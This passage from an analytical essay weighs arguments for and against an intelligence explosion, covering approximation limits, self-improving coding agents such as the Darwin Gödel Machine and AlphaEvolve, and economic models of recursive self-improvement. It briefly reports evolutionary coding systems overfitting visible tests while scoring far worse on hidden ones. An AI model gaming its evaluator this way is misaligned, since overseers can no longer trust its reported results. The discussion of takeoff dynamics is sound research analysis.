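Gwern's main reply is that the theorems behind such analogies concern exact answers in the worst case, and an intelligent agent seldom needs either. Researchers have solved a travelling salesman problem with 85,900 cities exactly. By 2007, they had also found a route through 1,904,711 cities worldwide that was within 0.0474 per cent of the optimum. Naam used protein folding as an example of an intractable problem, but DeepMind later built AlphaFold 2, which accurately predicts the shapes of many proteins without simulating their physics in full.

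Approximation isn't always easy, however. The maximum cut problem is to divide a network into two groups so that the links between them have the greatest total weight. *Solving maximum cut problems by simulated annealing* cites a polynomial-time method that finds a solution worth about 88 per cent of the optimum when all weights are positive. It also cites a proof that no polynomial-time method can guarantee a higher percentage if the Unique Games Conjecture, an unproved claim about the difficulty of approximation, is true. This limit again applies to worst-case guarantees, and a method may do much better on the networks found in practice.

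Hardness limits people as much as machines. Gwern quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who points out that to defeat humanity, robots would only need better imperfect methods than the ones evolution gave us, not quick solutions to every hard problem. Two agents can face the same exponential growth in difficulty and still differ greatly in how large a problem they can handle, because one has faster hardware, better code or more computers.

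Small differences in ability can also have large effects. Gwern gives figures of about 760 million neurons for a cat and 86 billion for a human, and each added neuron probably contributed less than the one before. Yet humans went to the Moon and drove other species to extinction. A shipping company with profit margins of a few per cent would gain a major advantage over its rivals by planning its routes 1 or 2 per cent better. Advantages also accumulate over repeated contests. Magnus Carlsen's peak chess rating was about 2,882, and the program Komodo was rated 3,358 in 2016, which implies that it would score about 94 per cent against him. If every game had a winner, Komodo would win a five-game match about 99.8 per cent of the time.

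Gwern's claim that any one of these objections destroys the argument from complexity is too strong, because the ease of approximation also helps the argument's defenders. If existing software can plan a route within 0.0474 per cent of the optimum, then on a journey of 40,000 kilometres even a perfect planner could save no more than 19 kilometres. On such a task, a superintelligent machine would have almost no advantage over a person with a laptop. Its advantage would have to come from tasks on which people and their tools are far from the best possible result, and complexity theory doesn't identify those tasks.

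In chess, programmers made a machine that no human could beat, though it was not close to the kind of optimum that annealing would take billions of years to guarantee. The program, Deep Rybka 3, was rated some 300 points above Carlsen's peak, although the comparison is rough because ratings for people and programs come from largely separate pools. Komodo would have been about a 5 to 2 favourite against it, so it was well short of perfect play.

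## Whether a system that improves its own optimiser escapes these limits

The limits of gradient descent and simulated annealing apply to a fixed method working on a fixed objective, and researchers often get round them by changing the method. Edmonds's algorithm, for example, quickly finds the matchings that annealing takes too long to find. A machine that could do such research could replace its own search method whenever progress stalled. It could also change its architecture, training data or training tasks. If each replacement were better at finding the next one, the limits of any single method would only be temporary.

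Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, contrasts a system that improves its own optimiser with ordinary self-improvement, in which a program tunes its settings but keeps the same basic algorithm and soon runs out of easy gains. In theory, a program that could repeatedly replace its algorithm would make gains that grow over time. Yampolskiy knew of no such working program at the time and considered it unproven that one could exist.

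The reply is that choosing an optimiser is itself a search. The search compares programs by how well they perform on some set of tasks, so it needs an evaluator, a procedure that measures this performance. Like any search, it can stop improving because no small change to the current design helps, or because it has found the best design.

Tuning a step size shows how both arguments can be right. On f(x) = x², gradient descent multiplies x by 1 − 2α at each step, where α is the step size, so with α = 0.1 the factor is 0.8. Suppose a second search adjusts α to minimise (1 − 2α)², the value of f after one step from x = 1. If it also uses gradient descent with a step size of 0.1, it changes α to 0.42, then 0.484, then 0.4968. The factor falls to 0.16, 0.032 and 0.0064, so the optimiser improves fivefold in every round. But the lowest value of f is still 0, and the second search has its own minimum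 at α = 0.5, where the optimiser needs only one step. A third search could tune the second, but the optimiser would still need that one step.

On the two-valley function, by contrast, a different step size took the search to the better valley. Changing the optimiser can therefore improve the final answer as well as the speed of reaching it. The general arguments don't establish how far a search over optimisers can go, so attempts to build such a search are better evidence.

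### From proofs to training

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine in 2003. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) explains that the machine rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite increases its expected utility, a measure of how well it is likely to achieve its goal. It can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for proofs. The proof must also show that making the change now is better than continuing to look for alternatives, so the machine doesn't just take the first small improvement it finds. Every change must be justified by the machine's original axioms and definition of utility.

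Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, point out that such proofs are impossible in practice for real AI systems. Even a tool for running tests may confuse a programming agent if it was designed for a different setup. Yampolskiy adds a theoretical difficulty, Löb's theorem, which implies that a consistent and sufficiently powerful mathematical system can't prove that everything it proves is true. A machine therefore can't use its own axioms to prove that a successor with the same axioms will reach only true conclusions.

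Learned optimisers rely on training instead of proof. In 2016, Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues trained a neural network to choose the steps by which other networks learn. It beat standard hand-designed methods on problems similar to those it had trained on, but failed on networks with a different kind of artificial neuron. The researchers set the training problems and the objective, and trained the optimiser with a hand-designed method. In 2021, Metz and colleagues removed part of this dependence on human design by using learned optimisers to train themselves, with selection among a population of them.

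### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) searches for better programs by testing them. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how a programmer first supplies instructions, an example program and an evaluator. A language model proposes changes to programs from a database, the evaluator scores the results, and the best correct programs go back into the database. The system keeps some variety there so that the search doesn't settle on one design too early.

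One of AlphaEvolve's first tasks was to find ways to multiply matrices, which are tables of numbers, with as few multiplications as possible. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), it matched the best known result for 38 of 54 matrix sizes and improved on it for 14. The largest improvement the lectures mention was from 66 multiplications to 63. For 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers, AlphaEvolve found a method that uses 48, one fewer than a method from 1969.

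A later project used AlphaEvolve to improve an optimiser. The work of multiplying two n × n matrices grows roughly as n^ω, and mathematicians try to prove smaller upper bounds on the exponent ω. In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026), an optimisation program ran for about five hours to find such a bound. AlphaEvolve rewrote that program and got a smaller bound. Each new version started from the best solution its parent had found. However, ω can't be less than 2, because the answer alone has n² entries, so no rewrite of the optimiser could produce a correct bound below 2. AlphaEvolve has also helped to establish new limits on optimisation. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) cites a project that used it to show how hard it is to approximate the best solution to problems such as a version of the travelling salesman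 problem.

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examines 121 runs, each of 100 iterations, of four similar systems, one of which also adapts its search strategy as it runs. The typical pattern was "jackpot-then-flat", a large gain followed by a plateau. The median run found its best program about three-quarters of the way through on mathematical tasks and about halfway through on programming contests. About 30 per cent of the lines of code that the systems added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier, so much of the search was repetitive.

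The systems may have plateaued before finding the best possible programs. They most often adjusted numerical settings, although structural changes and speed-ups were more likely to raise the score. A better search strategy might therefore have got further, as the reply predicts.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues applied this kind of search to the program that makes the changes. Their Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one programming agent, a language model with code that lets it run commands and edit files. In each iteration, the system picks an agent from an archive. A separate model reads that agent's test logs and suggests an improvement, the agent writes it into its own code, and the system tests the result. Any new agent that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent. Since rewriting itself is a programming task, an agent that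 gets better at programming should also get better at rewriting itself.

After 80 iterations, the best agent's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from Python projects, had risen from 20 to 50 per cent. On the full Polyglot benchmark, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The researchers also tried three simpler versions of the system. The table gives the Polyglot scores on a subset of 50 tasks.

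| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

When the starting agent made every change, the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points, though progress soon tapered off. Recursion, in which improved agents make the next changes, accounts for the other 11 points of the full system's gain. The archive mattered even more than recursion. It let the search pass through worse designs, as simulated annealing does, and two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents.

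About half of the new agents could no longer edit code. The commenter who predicted in 2008 that an AI operating on itself would mostly produce dead AIs was nearly right, but the archive made the failures harmless.

Some of the improvements carried over to other models. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent solved 19 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks and the final one 59.5 per cent. On Polyglot, however, the researchers had evolved the agent with OpenAI's o3-mini. When they replaced that model with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent scored 35.6 per cent and the final one only 36.8 per cent. The agent's new code may have compensated for weaknesses in o3-mini that Claude 3.7 Sonnet didn't have.

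The language models, the benchmarks and the rules for choosing parent agents stayed fixed. Those rules excluded any agent with a perfect score, and the benchmark couldn't detect an improvement to such an agent anyway. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000. Zhang, Hu and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would bring further gains.

Other systems loosen some of these restrictions. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* mentions two, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, that can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which scores an agent by the descendants it produces. This comes closer to measuring the ability that recursive self-improvement needs, because an agent can do well on benchmark tasks and still be poor at designing its successor.

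### Agents that run training experiments

In 2026, several teams let agents work on how language models are trained, a part of the loop that the Darwin Gödel Machine had left out. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that automated researchers improved the training recipe for a small model with 124 million parameters, cutting the time to reach a fixed loss from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes.

*AutoResearch-RL* (2026) tracked a similar search over a week. Its agent edits training code and learns from the results which kinds of edit tend to help, so the search method should improve too. The score is the model's loss in bits per byte of text, and lower is better. The last column is calculated from the other figures.

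| Duration | Experiments | Bits per byte | Improvement per doubling of experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 101 | 2.681 | – |
| 16 hours | 205 | 2.661 | 0.020 |
| 48 hours | 618 | 2.634 | 0.017 |
| 168 hours | 2,147 | 2.608 | 0.014 |

The score was still improving at the end of the week, but the average experiment in the last five days improved it only about an eleventh as much as one on the second night. The agent learned to search better, but not fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

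In *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave four agents a broader task. Together, the agents had to turn Qwen3-4B-Base, a raw model with four billion parameters, into a capable general assistant. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 5.5 and had eight graphics processors. The agents could write their own training programs and choose among public data sets, but they couldn't use another model as a teacher or change the evaluator.

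Over 104 hours and 500 jobs, the agents raised the model's average score on six kinds of task from 15.9 to 67.3. On a second set of tests, which was hidden from the agents, it rose from 9.2 to 48.2. The official version that Qwen's developers had trained to follow instructions did about equally well, scoring 66.5 and 47.9.

The agents improved their optimiser. One noticed that its model often got stuck repeating itself when it always chose the most likely next token, as the evaluator required on most tasks. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, didn't fix this because the practice answers were generated with more randomness and rarely contained such loops. The agent rewrote the training program so that a quarter of the practice answers always used the most likely token. With this change and a new set of problems, the score rose from 49.7 to 57.3, and the other three agents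 copied the method.

But progress slowed sharply after the first day. The best score reached about 60 after $2,400 of computing, or roughly $55 a point, and the last six points cost about $8,000, or $1,300 a point. Zhou and colleagues describe the search as "stochastic black-box hill climbing", and it seems to have ended in something like a local optimum. Within an hour, all four agents had chosen the same collection of reasoning examples as their main data source. One agent later started again with different data but abandoned the attempt because its new model scored about 55 when the team's best was near 62.

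A model of that size can score above the plateau. Qwen's developers had also released a four-billion-parameter reasoning model, which scored 80.5 and 63.0 on the two sets of tests. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the developers describe using larger models to train their small ones, which the agents weren't allowed to do. Zhou and colleagues think the clearest obstacle was a lack of different ideas, which is unsurprising given that the agents were four copies of the same model. This weakens the argument from copying, because a thousand copies of one researcher may all try the same ideas.

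The agents also spent 87 per cent of their time waiting for jobs to finish and about 9 per cent working, so the project would have taken almost as long even if they had thought infinitely fast.

### What stayed outside the loop

In all these experiments, people supplied the evaluator and kept some essential part of the system fixed. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrote the code around a language model but not the model itself. The agents in *Athanor* trained a model much weaker than their own, which didn't make them better at research. AlphaEvolve comes closer to a full loop of self-improvement. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) lists more efficient training of language models and simpler circuits for AI chips among AlphaEvolve's results. Both could contribute to the next model that AlphaEvolve runs on, but people decide whether to use them and still do much of the other work.

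The evidence therefore neither establishes nor rules out an open-ended loop, in which a system improves everything that limits it and its successor does the same. The experiments were short, and a plateau with a fixed model doesn't show much about what would happen if the model also improved. The jump to 59.5 per cent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet suggests that the fixed model had partly limited the Darwin Gödel Machine's performance.

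### How much room is left

For any given task and computer, there is a minimum time that a program can take. A program that takes four times as long is 25 per cent efficient, so rewriting it can double its speed only twice, first to 50 per cent efficiency and then to 100. More generally, a program with efficiency e can double its speed at most log₂(1/e) times. A program one-millionth as fast as the best possible one can therefore double its speed only about 20 times, however intelligent its programmer is.

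Nobody knows how efficient today's AI systems are, and no general procedure can find the fastest program for every task. The automated researchers' training recipe was about 1.8 times as fast as the old one. If the old recipe was 25 per cent efficient, the new one is about 46 per cent efficient, and its speed can double little more than once. If the old recipe was 1 per cent efficient, the new one's speed can double almost six times.

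A program can also stop improving long before it reaches the bound. Yudkowsky's example is a compiler that optimises its own code. For a similar program, Yampolskiy imagines speed-ups of perhaps 20 per cent, then 3 per cent, and soon nothing. Three decades of compiler research made typical programs only about three to eight times as fast, whereas better algorithms have made some physics simulations roughly a thousand times as fast.

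The bound applies to the resources one task needs on one machine, so faster hardware or a different task changes it. It is therefore a better argument against endless software improvement than against a large, sudden rise, such as twenty doublings in a few months, which would ordinarily count as an explosion.

### Results that a program can check

All the recent systems depend on automatic scores. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* notes that such scores suit algorithms, proofs and code, but that complex biology, clinical medicine, ecosystems and social science often lack cheap and clear evaluators. A loop that needs a score after every change may stall in these fields, which is close to Salvaggio's objection. It could still learn from experiments, as people do, but a clinical trial can take years. So the lack of a quick evaluator is a stronger reason to doubt sudden progress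 in these fields than to expect a low limit on eventual progress.

An evaluator can also reward the wrong thing. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored programming-contest entries on hidden tests and found that two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30 per cent of the problems. On one problem, a system lost 1,610 rating points on the hidden tests although its visible score had risen. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which used AlphaEvolve for safety research, recommends tracking measures that the system isn't trying to improve. This matters more with a stronger optimiser, which is better at finding flaws in the evaluator.

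Replacing the evaluator doesn't remove the problem, since something still has to judge whether the new one is better. Yampolskiy raises the related difficulty that nobody knows how to test for intelligence well above their own. This is less serious where checking an answer is easier than finding it. A chess program can test its successor by playing against it, and a simple program can check a proof that no person could have found. It is more serious for something like a thirty-year economic plan, which can't be tested in either way.

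### Arguments from logic and self-knowledge

Some of Yampolskiy's other arguments are meant to show that self-improvement can achieve very little in principle. One is a result by Matt Mahoney about algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. Suppose a program repeatedly rewrites itself without any outside information. Reproducing its nth version requires only the first version and the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits to write down. After a million rewrites, the program's complexity can have grown by only about 20 bits.

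This limits information, which is not the same as ability. A short program that searched every possible game of chess would play perfectly if it had enough time, and a self-improving program could use computing time to turn such a slow method into a fast one. A system that runs experiments or reads new data gains information from outside, so the result doesn't apply to it.

Yampolskiy also sketches a proof that intentional self-improvement is impossible. Suppose a program can't solve a certain problem, but rewrites itself into one that can. The rewriting was part of solving the problem, so the original program could solve it after all, which is a contradiction. The argument works only if the problems a program "can solve" include those it could solve after rewriting itself. In that sense, a newborn who will later learn calculus can already do it. The proof also doesn't limit how much more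 the later version can do in an hour.

His worry about self-understanding is harder to dismiss. A squirrel can't understand a squirrel's brain, and a system may become harder to understand as it grows more capable. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) develops a similar idea into a proposed threshold for sustained self-improvement. It starts from John von Neumann's observation that machines usually build things simpler than themselves, while living organisms can produce more complex descendants. Von Neumann thought this becomes possible above a critical level of complexity, which he linked to self-reproduction.

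The proposed equivalent for AI is introspection, a system's capacity to simulate its own operation and test changes to it. The logician Stephen Kleene proved that a program can obtain and use a complete description of itself. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang use his theorem to construct an introspective program, and they suggest that a system needs this capacity to improve itself fully and without outside help. They judge that current language models have only "quasi-introspection". The models can monitor some of their own behaviour, but there is no evidence that they can fully access their own workings. Existing self-improvement loops tend to level off quickly, and without external feedback, models often make their reasoning worse when they try to correct it.

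The threshold is a hypothesis, as its proposers acknowledge, and nobody can yet measure a model's complexity against it. Kleene's theorem shows that self-description is possible, not that improvement requires it. The failures without external feedback also have a simpler explanation, since a system that can't tell right answers from wrong ones will struggle whether or not it understands itself. A system can design a better successor without simulating itself, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did on a small scale. Von Neumann's own example supports this, because living organisms carry a description of themselves in their DNA and evolved into more complex forms long before any of them could read it.

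## Whether compounding outruns diminishing returns

A system that improves itself gets better at finding improvements, but the next improvement may also be harder to find than the last. To compare the two effects, economists usually start from one equation,

dA/dt = kA^r,

where A is the level of ability and k sets the pace. The power r is the growth exponent. If r is 1, growth is exponential. If r is below 1, the proportional growth rate falls as A rises, and if r is above 1, growth is singular.

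Given enough time, small differences in r have enormous effects. In this table A starts at 1 and k is 1.

| Growth exponent | t = 1 | t = 5 | t = 9 | t = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.59 | 58 | 613 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 148 | 8,103 | 22,026 |
| 1.1 | 2.87 | 1,024 | 10 billion | infinite |

Neighbouring rows differ by only about 5 per cent at t = 1, but by t = 9 the last row is about 16 million times the first. None of the three has a ceiling, because diminishing returns in this equation slow growth but never stop it. Ord regards that as a by-product of the simple formula, and other equations do level off.

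### Where the exponent comes from

The economist Charles Jones published a model of research in 1995 that shows what determines r. In it, technology A grows at the rate

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β),

where L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The power λ is at most 1 and allows for duplicated effort, since two teams may make the same discovery or spend their time coordinating. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers produce only about 52 per cent more. The power β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, then once A has quadrupled, the same researchers achieve half the proportional growth they did before.

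With a fixed number of researchers, the exponent on A is 1 − β, so growth is slower than exponential. Jones thought technology had kept growing exponentially because the population, and with it the number of researchers, had grown too.

Now suppose that an AI can do research as well as a person, and let A be its computational efficiency. A fixed stock of computing power C then supplies CA researchers. Replacing L with CA gives

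dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β).

So r = 1 + λ − β, and growth is singular if λ is greater than β. Compounding outruns diminishing returns if the gain from extra researchers, after accounting for duplicated work, more than offsets the growing difficulty of the research.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson express the same condition as a ratio in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In Jones's model, the proportional growth rate of A is δL^λ A^(−β). For that rate to stay constant, L^λ must grow as fast as A^β, so each doubling of research effort brings λ/β doublings of efficiency. The ratio λ/β is called the returns to software research. If it is above 1, each doubling of effort more than doubles efficiency, which provides enough additional AI researchers to more than double effort again.

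Eth and Davidson also use r for their ratio, which is easy to confuse with the growth exponent. Both numbers rise above 1 at the same point, but they usually differ. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, the growth exponent is 1.1 and the ratio is 1.2. If λ is 0.2 and β is 0.1, the exponent is still 1.1 but the ratio is 2.

### Estimates of the returns

Ideas get harder to find in most fields that economists have studied. The best-known evidence comes from Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020). Thorstad cites their finding that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, while the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years (Moore's law).

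Yet these figures imply high returns in Eth and Davidson's sense, which fits Vassar's point about chips in the 2008 debate. To keep the pace constant, the industry had to increase its research effort about eighteen-fold, or a little over four doublings. Over the same 43 years, the number of transistors doubled about 21 times, or roughly five times for each doubling of effort. Falling research productivity means that β is above zero, but not that it is greater than λ. But the comparison doesn't show whether better chips could have replaced the engineers and factories that produced them.

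*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites Eth and Davidson and an earlier survey by Ege Erdil and colleagues. Both estimated from historical data that progress in software and AI algorithms would not keep accelerating if AI didn't feed back into research. It is less clear whether full automation would change that. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) describes the survey's evidence on this point as imperfect and mixed, although that evidence leaves returns above 1 possible.

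Researchers disagree about how fast AI software improves. Cunningham and colleagues collect several estimates of yearly efficiency growth, meaning the fall in the computation needed to reach a given ability. They report that the staff of leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year and the stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. If research effort triples every year, the efficiency estimates imply the returns in the last column. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training a language model.

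| What the estimate covers | Efficiency growth per year | Implied returns |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.4 |
| Pretraining, frontier models | 2.5-fold | 0.8 |
| Pretraining, an earlier estimate | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| All stages of development | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| All stages, a 2026 estimate | 10-fold | 2.1 |

The range includes both a loop that fades and one that explodes. The implied returns also depend on how fast effort is assumed to grow. If it only doubled each year, they would all be about 1.6 times as high.

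Returns above 1 are enough for progress to accelerate on its own only if AI can fully replace human researchers. Until it can, Cunningham and colleagues multiply the returns by how much a 1 per cent gain in efficiency raises capability, and by how much a 1 per cent gain in capability adds to research effort. Progress accelerates on its own only if the product exceeds 1. For example, if returns are 1.2 and capability rises in step with efficiency, but each 1 per cent gain in capability adds half a per cent to research effort, the product is 0.6. Their rough calibration puts today's feedback loop at about three-fifths of the strength required, though it appears to be getting stronger.

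In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects to treating research labour as a single quantity. If it were one, a large enough crowd of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He separates efficiency, the amount of research an AI does per unit of computing power, from capability, the share of research tasks it can do. Efficiency gains alone eventually stall because people still have to do the remaining tasks, while capability gains alone stall because a fixed stock of chips has to cover more tasks. An explosion needs returns above 1 on both.

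The model allows for AI that can do only some research tasks, which makes it easier to compare with current systems. Using Tadepalli's figure for how easily one research task can make up for another, automating half the tasks could raise research output at most about sixfold, and automating 90 per cent at most about 370-fold, even with unlimited computing power. These limits rise quickly because all the human researchers can concentrate on the remaining tasks.

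He estimates returns of 3.45 for capability (95 per cent interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). An explosion followed in 49 per cent of his simulations, but it is more informative to see how that share varies with the speed of efficiency progress. It was zero in the fifth of simulations with the slowest progress and 85 per cent in the fifth with the fastest.

The capability estimate also depends on a questionable measure, the time horizon published by the evaluation organisation METR. This is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Ord points out that the horizon could become infinite without the model becoming as intelligent as a person, because that would only mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the test. The model might still learn slowly from experience or lack creativity.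 If AI research needs those abilities, a rising time horizon overstates how much of it AI can take over.

### When experiments run short

Tadepalli's model counts only the computing power that runs AI researchers. Those researchers also need computing power for experiments, and a software explosion would multiply the researchers without adding chips. The consequences depend on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose thought and experiments carry equal weight in research, and thought grows a millionfold while the computing power for experiments stays fixed.

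| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort multiplied by |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 250,000 |

If the elasticity of substitution between compute and cognitive labour is below 1, no amount of extra thought can raise research effort past a fixed limit. Whitfill and Wu show that an explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as technology advances. In that case human researchers could have set one off by themselves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

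They tried to measure the elasticity from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over this period. If the companies could easily replace people with computing, they should have bought much more computing per employee. In the first analysis they did, and the estimated elasticity was 2.58, well above the threshold.

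But a useful experiment may have to be nearly as large as the best current model, and those models grew too. In their second analysis, Whitfill and Wu therefore measured the input as the number of near-frontier experiments a company could afford, each of which became more expensive relative to wages. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. Their economic model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

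Averaging these two results would be a mistake, because they come from only 27 yearly observations and the researchers had no direct record of what each company spent on experiments. They assumed it was always a third of what the company spent on training. This assumption also fixes how many frontier experiments a company could afford, so the second estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only 10 per cent of its research and development computing for final training runs and the rest for experiments. The definitions may differ, but nobody can settle the matter this way until companies publish better figures.

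The number of experiments researchers can run depends on the size of each experiment as well as the number of chips. If they can predict the result of a full-scale experiment from one a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand with the same compute. Whitfill and Wu treat this advantage as constant. AI systems that were better than people at choosing small experiments and extrapolating from them would ease the bottleneck, but only until they reached the smallest informative scale. Companies can also spend revenue from better AI on more chips. Hardware would then no longer be fixed, but the speed of the loop would depend on how long it takes to build factories and power stations.

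### Thorstad's objections and the replies

Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt that intelligence will grow fast enough, for long enough, to produce an explosion. He argues that advocates of an intelligence explosion have yet to meet the burden of proof, though he doesn't claim that it is physically impossible.

Thorstad says the burden of proof is heavy because extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, and he finds Chalmers's evidence much weaker than that. Chalmers suggests that gains in intelligence always bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems, which would keep r from falling below 1 in the growth model. His evidence is that Alan Turing could design a computer, while an average person, whose design ability was only slightly lower, could design nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the beginning of computing,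 when easy discoveries were plentiful. He adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers.

Both criticisms seem right, but how much evidence an advocate needs depends on the claim. Hyperbolic growth through many orders of magnitude is a much more extraordinary claim than a period in which AI research runs several times faster than before. Kremer's population series shows that growth rates have risen several thousandfold before, though over a million years.

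Thorstad's second reason is that good ideas become harder to find. The number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research fell from more than forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. From 1971 to 1991, rich countries raised agricultural research spending by more than 60 per cent, yet growth in crop yields dropped by 15 per cent. Thorstad adds that artificial researchers would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problem rather than the researchers. Even a small decline in productivity would become large when compounded over many cycles.

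Jones's model already includes that compounding. With λ above β, growth accelerates even though each idea is harder to find than the last. The objection is stronger if β itself rises as the easy gains run out. That could well happen in AI, where some gains are available only once. Tadepalli gives the example of removing duplicated text from training data.

Bottlenecks are a separate worry, because one slow step can hold up an otherwise fast process. If programmers can speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm's work but not the remaining tenth, the whole can never run more than ten times as fast. Cunningham and colleagues reach a similar result for AI development, which they expect to proceed in "growth spurts". If training depends on two processes that use equal amounts of computing, and AI can improve only one of them, making that one a hundred times as efficient nearly doubles overall efficiency.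 Improving it further adds almost nothing.

A capable AI would work on whatever process was holding it back, so a software bottleneck may only interrupt an explosion. Human judgement, slow experiments and the construction of chip factories are harder bottlenecks to get round. However, Thorstad's claim that a single bottleneck would halt an explosion is too strong, because the effect depends on when the bottleneck starts to bind. A limit of ten times today's speed would still allow a dangerous acceleration.

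He also argues from physics that endless growth in hardware is implausible, because chips with more transistors need more power and overheat, new factories cost billions of dollars, and the smallest transistors are only about ten atoms across. These constraints don't rule out a software explosion, which would take place on existing chips, but they do limit how far growth could go afterwards.

Finally, Thorstad thinks that intelligence rises much more slowly than the resources used to produce it. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential growth in computing power brought at best linear gains in performance. Exponential growth in intelligence would then need even faster growth in resources.

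Part of this pattern comes from the choice of scale, since linear growth in Elo points is exponential growth in the odds of winning. This explanation helps less with weather forecasts, where people want accuracy itself, and accuracy has a maximum. A better reply is that the loop in Jones's model doesn't require smarter researchers. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many of them. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" and thinks it understates what is possible, because an AI could also work on raising its intelligence. But Thorstad's objection still applies to arguments that go from a large number of researchers to minds as far beyond us as we are beyond mice.

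Smarter researchers might be better only at work that a program can check, such as making algorithms more efficient. Cunningham and colleagues point out that growth inside the self-improvement loop could then be explosive with little effect on the economy.

### Every turn of the loop takes time

The equation dA/dt = kA^r treats improvement as continuous, so any gain immediately speeds up the search for the next. In reality, an AI must first design, train and test its successor. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time, and shows that it matters more than the size of the gains in determining whether growth reaches infinity in a finite time.

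If r = 2 and both k and the starting level equal 1, A reaches infinity at t = 1 in the continuous equation. If the gains instead arrive once per generation, each generation adds A² to A, and the level goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. This growth is faster than any exponential, but A never reaches infinity, because only a finite number of generations fit into any finite period and each adds a finite amount. The same is true of any finite gains, however large, as long as the generation time cannot fall below some fixed minimum.

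Singular growth therefore needs infinitely many turns in a finite time. Ord proves that it occurs if and only if two conditions hold:

1. The generation times have a finite sum.
2. The gains have a sum that grows without limit.

The first condition requires generation times to shrink towards zero fast enough that their sum stays finite. Times of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to 1. Times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also shrink towards zero, yet their sum grows without limit, but slowly, taking 12,367 generations to pass 10. The second condition is much easier to meet, because the gains can even shrink as long as their sum doesn't level off.

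Neither condition can make up for a failure of the other, which Ord illustrates with two strange loops. In the first, the nth turn takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A, but the loop isn't singular. The second loop is singular, even though its nth turn adds only 1/n to A and takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is only slightly less time.

This classification is a poor guide to danger. If A starts at 1, the first loop raises it to a 620-digit number in just over two years. The second takes about 64 years to add 100 and about 101 years to reach infinity. Proving whether growth is singular would therefore not settle whether a hard takeoff will occur.

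### Solomonoff's doublings

In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a case like Yudkowsky's example of engineers who run on the chips they improve. The first doubling of speed takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on. The times add up to four years, at which point speed becomes infinite in the model. This case meets both of Ord's conditions.

The roboticist Hans Moravec later found that the improvement didn't have to be exponential. It would suffice for nth-generation machines to be n² times as fast as the first, but n times as fast would not quite be enough.

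The generation time probably can't keep halving. Chip-making needs growing amounts of labour and capital, and a factory takes time to build however fast its designers think. Suppose each doubling takes at least a month.

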